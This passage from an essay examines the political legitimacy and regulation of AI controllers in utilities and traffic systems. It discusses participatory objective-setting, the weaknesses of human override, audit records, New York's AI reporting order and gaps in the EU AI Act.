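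In *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City*, a commentary on Lazar's lectures, Jørgensen (2023) says one of Lazar's most important insights is that designing and managing such systems is a form of governance. On a grid, that would include choosing how heavily a shutoff program weighs fire risk against lost electricity. This weighting helps determine which towns lose power, though an engineer may regard it as a technical setting.

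Instrumentalists about political authority deny that procedure has value of its own. Richard Arneson, who defended this view in 2003, held that democracy is legitimate only to the extent that it produces better results than the alternatives. An instrumentalist would have to prefer an unaccountable controller if it reliably left everyone's rights better protected. Lazar's defenders can reply that a population which cannot check a controller cannot know that it is producing those results, or stop it if it no longer does. This reply supports procedure only as a safeguard, so it does not establish that people would have a complaint against a controller that really was reliable. On that point, the two sides disagree about what people are owed.

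The publicity requirement also does not specify what a good explanation would contain. An operator could publish every number in a neural network without helping residents understand why their street went dark. It could also give a short, plausible account that did not match how the system had produced the decision. A useful explanation would give residents enough information to check whether the operator had followed its own rules and to dispute those rules.

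Lazar developed much of this theory for online platforms because older accounts of legitimate power focus on the state. Many water and power companies already answer to a city or a regulator, so those older accounts fit them fairly well. But in one respect his standards matter more here than online, because people can leave a social network more easily than they can give up their water supply.

### Whether AI adds a wrong of its own

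The Texas power cuts, the Xcel lockout and the long waits at Minnesota's ramp meters all happened without any reported use of AI. If AI had made the same decisions for the same reasons, with the same chance to appeal, most of the people affected would probably have had no additional complaint. A household might even prefer to have a machine choose at random which streets lose power, rather than an official who could favour friends.

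AI can still make the old wrong worse. A company that once sent every customer the same message can now tailor millions of messages, and a controller that adjusts each home separately can find the people who will put up with the most. IEET's *Algocracy as Hypernudging*, an article on Yeung's work, treats the spread of such systems as a possible threat to human freedom and agency. That threat comes from how widely and precisely the systems influence people, so it differs from the old wrong in degree.

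Some philosophers think there is also a difference in kind, because a machine cannot take responsibility for a decision or recognise the person it affects. This objection is strongest for decisions that require judgement about an individual, such as whether to disconnect a family that has not paid its bill. It is weaker for setting a speed limit, which nobody expects an official to work out with each driver in mind. The objection also applies to older software, which takes no responsibility either.

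Delegation adds a separate wrong when it breaks the terms on which people granted the power. If voters authorise a commission to ration water because they can question its members and remove them, the commission has no right to hand the decision to a system that its members cannot explain or overrule. Under an old legal maxim, someone with delegated power may not delegate it further. The voters would have a complaint even if the system shared out the water exactly as the commission would have, because they had agreed to be governed by people who could answer to them.

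## Who sets the objective and who can stop the controller

Voters can hold a water commission to account for its controller only if they know the controller's objective and somebody can stop the controller. Institutions can add checks when they choose the objective, when they first switch the controller on, while it runs, and afterwards, when auditors examine its record. Most of the law on these checks concerns physical safety, and much less concerns the objective or who is left worse off.

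### Letting the affected people choose

WeBuildAI (2019) is one of the best-known methods for sharing the choice of objective. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues developed it with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers carry surplus food to organisations that serve people in need. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff repeatedly chose which of two recipients should get a donation, based on each recipient's distance, local poverty and time since its last delivery. Software learned a scoring rule from each person's choices. For every new donation, each person's rule ranked the possible recipients, and the rankings counted as votes. With ten recipients, for example, first place earned nine points and second place eight.

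When the researchers applied the combined rule to past donations, it sent food to poorer areas than the staff had, without making the drives longer. Participants also decided how much each group's votes should count, and they gave the charity's staff nearly half the total weight. People invited to share power may therefore choose to leave much of it with the organisation that invited them.

DeepMind trained an AI to find a rule for sharing money that people would vote for. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Raphael Koster and colleagues had groups of four play an investment game in which some players started with more money than others. Players paid into a fund, the fund grew, and a rule determined how it was shared out. The AI learned from simulated players which rule would win the most votes, and real players then preferred that rule to several designed by people.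 The AI's rule partly made up for the unequal start, and it returned almost nothing to players who contributed much less than half of what they had. Koster and colleagues warned that a system trained to win votes could favour a majority at a minority's expense.

The two-district example shows how this could happen on a power grid, where a penalty for unequal power cuts changes the controller's behaviour only if it exceeds $150,000. Suppose 60% of voters live in district B and want no penalty, while the 40% in A want $300,000. The median vote is zero and the average is $120,000, so the controller cuts A's power all 20 times whichever figure the city uses. If A's residents exaggerated and asked for $1 million, the average would rise to $400,000 and the controller would alternate the cuts between the districts. Averaging therefore gives people a reason to exaggerate, while using the median lets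 the majority decide alone.

Cities have since consulted far more people, but on broader questions. In early 2025, Bowling Green, Kentucky, and the surrounding county spent a month asking residents online what they wanted for the next 25 years. Nearly 8,000 people took part, proposing ideas anonymously and casting more than a million votes on them. AI software from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, grouped and summarised the results. Many proposals had wide support, but the participants were volunteers rather than a representative sample, and officials did not have to act on the results. Nobody voted on the kind of trade-off that a controller's objective has to specify, such as how much lost electricity to accept for a lower fire risk.

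Some large customers negotiate much more specific limits. Emerald AI, whose software reduces the load of data centres, told Utility Dive in June 2026 that utilities and data centres agree terms in advance, including the largest cut a utility may request, the minimum notice, and how often and for how long it may request cuts. A thermostat contract could contain the same terms, and Xcel's customers would then have known what the company was allowed to do in an emergency. Residents of a district facing blackouts, however, have no contract to negotiate.

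Critics object that participation can make a decision look approved without giving participants any power over it. Sherry Arnstein argued in 1969 that such consultation lets officials claim they considered every side while only some sides benefit. In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Mona Sloane and colleagues call the AI version "participation-washing". For example, a utility could hold ten workshops on the wording of its blackout notices and leave the order of the blackouts to its engineers. Residents have power over the objective only if different answers would have changed the settings. They also need a way to reopen the decision after living with its results.

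### Switching on in stages

An operator can introduce a controller one degree of delegation at a time. At first it runs beside the existing system without acting, and engineers record what it would have done. It then gives advice, later acts within narrow limits, and gains wider authority only after meeting targets the operator published beforehand. The targets should include harms that the objective leaves out, as the Twin Cities shutdown study did by timing ramp queues as well as freeway traffic.

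A trial can measure everyday effects within weeks but cannot rule out rare disasters. If a system runs for n independent years without a failure, the yearly chance of failure is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. In the invented delegation example, society gained only if that chance was under 0.67%, and showing this would take about 450 years without a failure. Running 45 copies for ten years would be weaker evidence, because copies of the same model can share a fault and fail on the same day.

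Operators need a tested way back to manual control. In December 2015, attackers broke into the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut power to about 225,000 customers. AI played no part in running those networks. Staff restored the supply within hours by going to substations and operating the equipment by hand, which they could do because the manual controls still existed and they knew how to use them.

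Skills fade after delegation, so an operator has to keep testing whether its crew can run the network manually. In a useful drill, the operator would hand control back to the crew at an unexpected hour, then measure how long they took to take over and how much service worsened. Drills cost money and may inconvenience customers, but if a utility considers one too dangerous on a quiet day, it should not count on manual control during a crisis.

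### Why human override weakens

An override prevents harm only if an operator notices that something is happening, recognises that the controller is wrong, and acts in time. If the chances of these steps are 80%, 70% and 50%, each given that the earlier steps succeeded, the override stops 28% of failures.

The faster a controller acts, the less chance people have to intervene. The 67 gantries on I-24 receive 134 decisions a minute, which would give one person less than half a second to check each. In a simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017), drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds to take back control from an automated car when nothing urgent was happening. Dispatchers can reasonably review a plan for tomorrow's power stations, but corrections to the grid's frequency happen too fast for them to approve each one.

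People are more likely to miss problems that are rare. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh found a related effect in 1993, when volunteers flew a simulated aircraft while automation monitored the engines. Volunteers caught 82% of the automation's failures when its reliability kept changing, but only 33% when it stayed constant. The difference disappeared when volunteers had only the engines to monitor, so part of the problem is that operators have other work to do.

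Even an accurate alarm can be of limited help when harmful decisions are rare, because most of its warnings can be false. Suppose one in 100,000 of the I-24 decisions is harmful, and an alarm detects 99% of harmful decisions but also goes off for 1% of harmless ones. In about 12 hours, staff would get roughly 1,000 false alarms and one real one.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured it in 1999 with students performing a simulated flight task. When a usually reliable computer aid failed to mention certain events, the students using it responded correctly to 59% of them, compared with 97% for students who had no aid. Students with the aid also followed its wrong recommendations about 65% of the time, although their instruments showed the error and they had been told the instruments were always right.

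Opaque systems make such errors harder to recognise, but explanations do not always help. Gagan Bansal and colleagues reported in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Showing control-room operators a plausible reason for every setting could therefore reduce overrides without improving decisions.

People do not always defer, however. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied staff in Pennsylvania who screened reports of child neglect with the help of a risk score. A fault made the software show some wrong scores, and staff were less likely to follow those, even when overriding one required a supervisor's approval. The staff had time to consider each case, and they had information besides the score. Infrastructure operators are more likely to have both when deciding whether to switch off a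 line tomorrow than when supervising a controller that acts every 30 seconds.

Operators can also practise finding errors. Airport security systems insert false images of weapons into X-ray pictures of luggage to keep screeners alert, and a control room could similarly insert simulated faults. It could also require human approval only for slow, serious decisions and rely on fixed limits for fast ones, as on I-24.

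Without measures like these, the person in charge may be blamed for things they couldn't control. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. Santee Cooper, which plans to use AI agents, told Utility Dive that human operators will remain responsible for accountability and risk management. Whether that protects customers depends on how much of the agents' activity the operators can see and stop.

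A customer's override avoids some of these weaknesses, since the person in an overheated room knows it is too hot. But it fails if customers don't know about an adjustment or cannot cancel it, as happened at Xcel. It also works only for equipment that a company can control house by house. Residents who share a circuit would need a collective override, such as a rule that suspends the controller and triggers a review after a set number of complaints. The threshold would have to be low enough for a small street to reach.

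### What an auditor needs

A record that shows only what the controller did cannot reveal whether its objective was at fault. An auditor also needs:

- the measurements and forecasts the controller received;
- the version of the model, objective, weights and constraints in force, and who approved them;
- the chosen action and the next-best alternatives, with their scores;
- any change that a safety guard or an operator made, with the reason;
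- the results for each street or ramp, including any wait or loss outside the objective.

With this record, the auditor can feed the old measurements into the saved model and check that it produces the same decision. They can also change a weight and calculate which district would have lost power instead. This second calculation is less reliable for roads, because drivers would have reacted to a different speed limit and changed the later measurements.

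Storage is not a serious obstacle. The I-24 policy's 34 million decisions over six months would need about 34 gigabytes at a kilobyte each, which fits on a memory card. Privacy is harder, because detailed thermostat records show when people are at home. The operator could give independent auditors the household data under strict controls, and publish totals for areas large enough to hide individuals but small enough to show unequal treatment.

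The record also has to be kept long enough. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires operators of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. That minimum may be enough to investigate a crash, but not to detect a burden that repeatedly falls on the same district. Suppose a log covers three emergencies, and district A lost power in all of them while district B kept it. If a coin toss had decided each cut, the same district would have lost power all three times in a quarter of cases, so the log would be weak evidence of a pattern. Coin tosses would cut off the same district 20 times out of 20 only about once in 500,000 cases, but an auditor could see such a run only if the utility had kept several years of records.

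### New York's reporting order

New York's Public Service Commission voted on 17 September 2026 to examine how gas, water and electric utilities use AI, as Walton reported. The utilities must list every use of AI in their operations and disclose their policies and procedures for it, and the commission will compare those policies with commonly accepted frameworks for governing AI. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) adds that they must report twice a year and state what kind of model they use, such as classical machine learning or generative AI. The first reports were due within 60 days, or by mid-November if the period ran from the vote.

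The order's definition of AI covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". Read literally, the definition could include a conventional dispatch program. It also covers forecasting tools, whose output can be used directly in dispatch.

The commission's list of risks includes algorithmic bias, poor transparency, cyberattacks and invented answers, so its concerns extend beyond safety. But the reported duties are to disclose and explain, not to ask customers which objective they want or to obtain their consent. An inventory could still help residents if the commission publishes enough of it, because they cannot challenge the objective of a system they have never heard of.

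### Europe's rules for safety components

The EU AI Act treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The rules for these high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. A system already in use before that date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private utility could therefore install a controller in November 2027 and keep it outside the rules as long as it did not significantly change the design.

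The Act also covers fewer operators than its list of sectors suggests. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a government must have designated the operator as a "critical entity", according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary. The same software is outside this category if an operator without that status uses it. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples of where the boundary falls:

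| AI system | High-risk |
|---|---|
| Monitors traffic and adjusts the lights | Yes |
| Analyses traffic without changing the signals | No |
| Acts as a pressure sensor in a water network | Yes |
| Detects anomalies to support critical decisions, such as grid shutdowns | Yes |
| Forecasts electricity demand to optimise the grid | No |
| Forecasts grid imbalances under human supervision | No |

The Commission accepts that a faulty imbalance forecast could lead to poor dispatch and affect the grid's stability. It still excludes the forecasting system because it sees no direct link between the forecast and the potential harm.

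The 2026 amendment also excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, unless its "failure or malfunctioning" would endanger health and safety. This exception suits faults such as a traffic signal showing green in two directions, but is poorly suited to a misspecified objective, because a controller that puts every delay on the same neighbourhood may be working exactly as its designers specified. One of the high-risk examples on the Commission's page is a traffic system that can prioritise some road users over others. The page lists better traffic flow as an advantage and attributes the high-risk label to the danger of accidents and blocked ambulances, but does not discuss whether the priorities are fair.

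The European Commission's *Article 14* requires high-risk systems to allow human oversight that reduces risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it safely and "remain aware" of automation bias. The experiments suggest that awareness alone is a weak remedy, because people who know that a system makes mistakes can still miss a particular one. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes a speaker who complains that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea".

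Responsibility for automation bias is also split between the companies that supply AI and the organisations that use it, a division that *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier) describes as asymmetric. A supplier can build a clear stop button, but the utility decides how many people work the night shift and whether they get into trouble for pressing it.

The Act exempts critical infrastructure from the provision that comes closest to addressing whether an objective is fair. The European Commission's *Article 27* requires public bodies and private providers of public services to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. They have to identify the groups it may harm and plan how to handle complaints. The exemption covers the whole category of critical infrastructure, and the 2026 amendment kept it. The Act's right to an explanation of individual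 decisions has the same exemption.

Gill-Pedro, a legal scholar at Lund University, argues that EU law does not prevent public authorities from carrying out broader assessments than Article 27 requires or from refusing to use AI, and that suppliers could not use EU law to challenge such decisions. The amendment also makes audits by group easier, because operators may now process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, in exceptional cases to look for bias if no other data would be adequate. However, operators are not required to look for bias.

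Since February 2025 the Act has banned one threat to consent, AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A message that persuades a customer not to cancel a thermostat adjustment would rarely do that much harm, so the ban would not cover most of the hypernudging that Yeung describes.

### Agency guidance and the remaining gap

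The voluntary guidance on operational technology from CISA and its partner agencies covers understanding AI, deciding whether a task needs it, governing its use, and building in oversight and safe failure. Its advice on human approval and fallback controls is more practical than the AI Act's general wording. But it is meant to keep equipment safe and secure, so an operator could follow all of it and still black out the same district every time it cuts power.

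| | Safety and security | Choice of objective | Fairness | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York order | Yes, through reporting | No | Bias named as a risk | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes, for safety components from December 2027 | No | Partly, through fundamental rights | Only a ban on harmful manipulation |
| Agency guidance | Yes, but voluntary | No | No | No |

Other laws fill part of this gap. Utility regulators can reject unfair prices, anti-discrimination law applies to some decisions, and elected councils can instruct the departments they control. But these powers were not designed for the weights inside a controller, and a regulator has to know a weight exists before it can object to it.

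### Checks that delay useful systems

Opponents argue that these safeguards keep useful technology off the network. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the 2026 amendment made mostly cosmetic changes and gave Brussels more time. The rules have also been hard to prepare for. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the technical standards that would let companies show they comply missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

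Ding and colleagues' estimates imply that 100 Chinese cities would forgo about $30 billion in net benefits by waiting a year to adopt adaptive traffic signals.

But a check can also make a system worth having. In the invented delegation example, society expected to lose $10 million a year. A check that halved the 1% risk of failure would turn this into a gain of $5 million a year, before counting the cost of the check. If the check cost more than that, society would do better to keep the old arrangement. The same check would be wasted on a controller whose worst failure was an uncomfortable office. This supports matching checks to the possible harm, as the AI Act's high-risk category is meant to do, though people can also be harmed in ways that aren't physical.

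### When elected bodies are unfair

Letting elected politicians set the objective does not guarantee fair treatment either, because a majority's representatives can reduce total travel time at a minority's expense. This happened without AI in the 1950s and 1960s, when public authorities routed the I-94 freeway through Rondo, the centre of Saint Paul's Black community, and demolished hundreds of homes. A city planner had proposed an alternative route beside railway tracks. Officials apologised in 2015.

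An AI controller with a published objective could be fairer than a council, since it would apply the same rule every day and leave a record that anyone could check, whereas officials can hide their reasons. But somebody still has to write the rule, and a council willing to sacrifice a neighbourhood could write that preference into the objective's weights.

Rules that an ordinary majority cannot change offer more protection against both the controller and the council. If a city decides that no district may bear more than 12 of 20 power cuts, the limit binds the controller at every dispatch, but it binds the council only if raising it requires more than a simple majority. But in a real emergency, the city might need to exceed the limit within minutes, so it would have to decide in advance who may do so, for how long, and what the district would receive afterwards.
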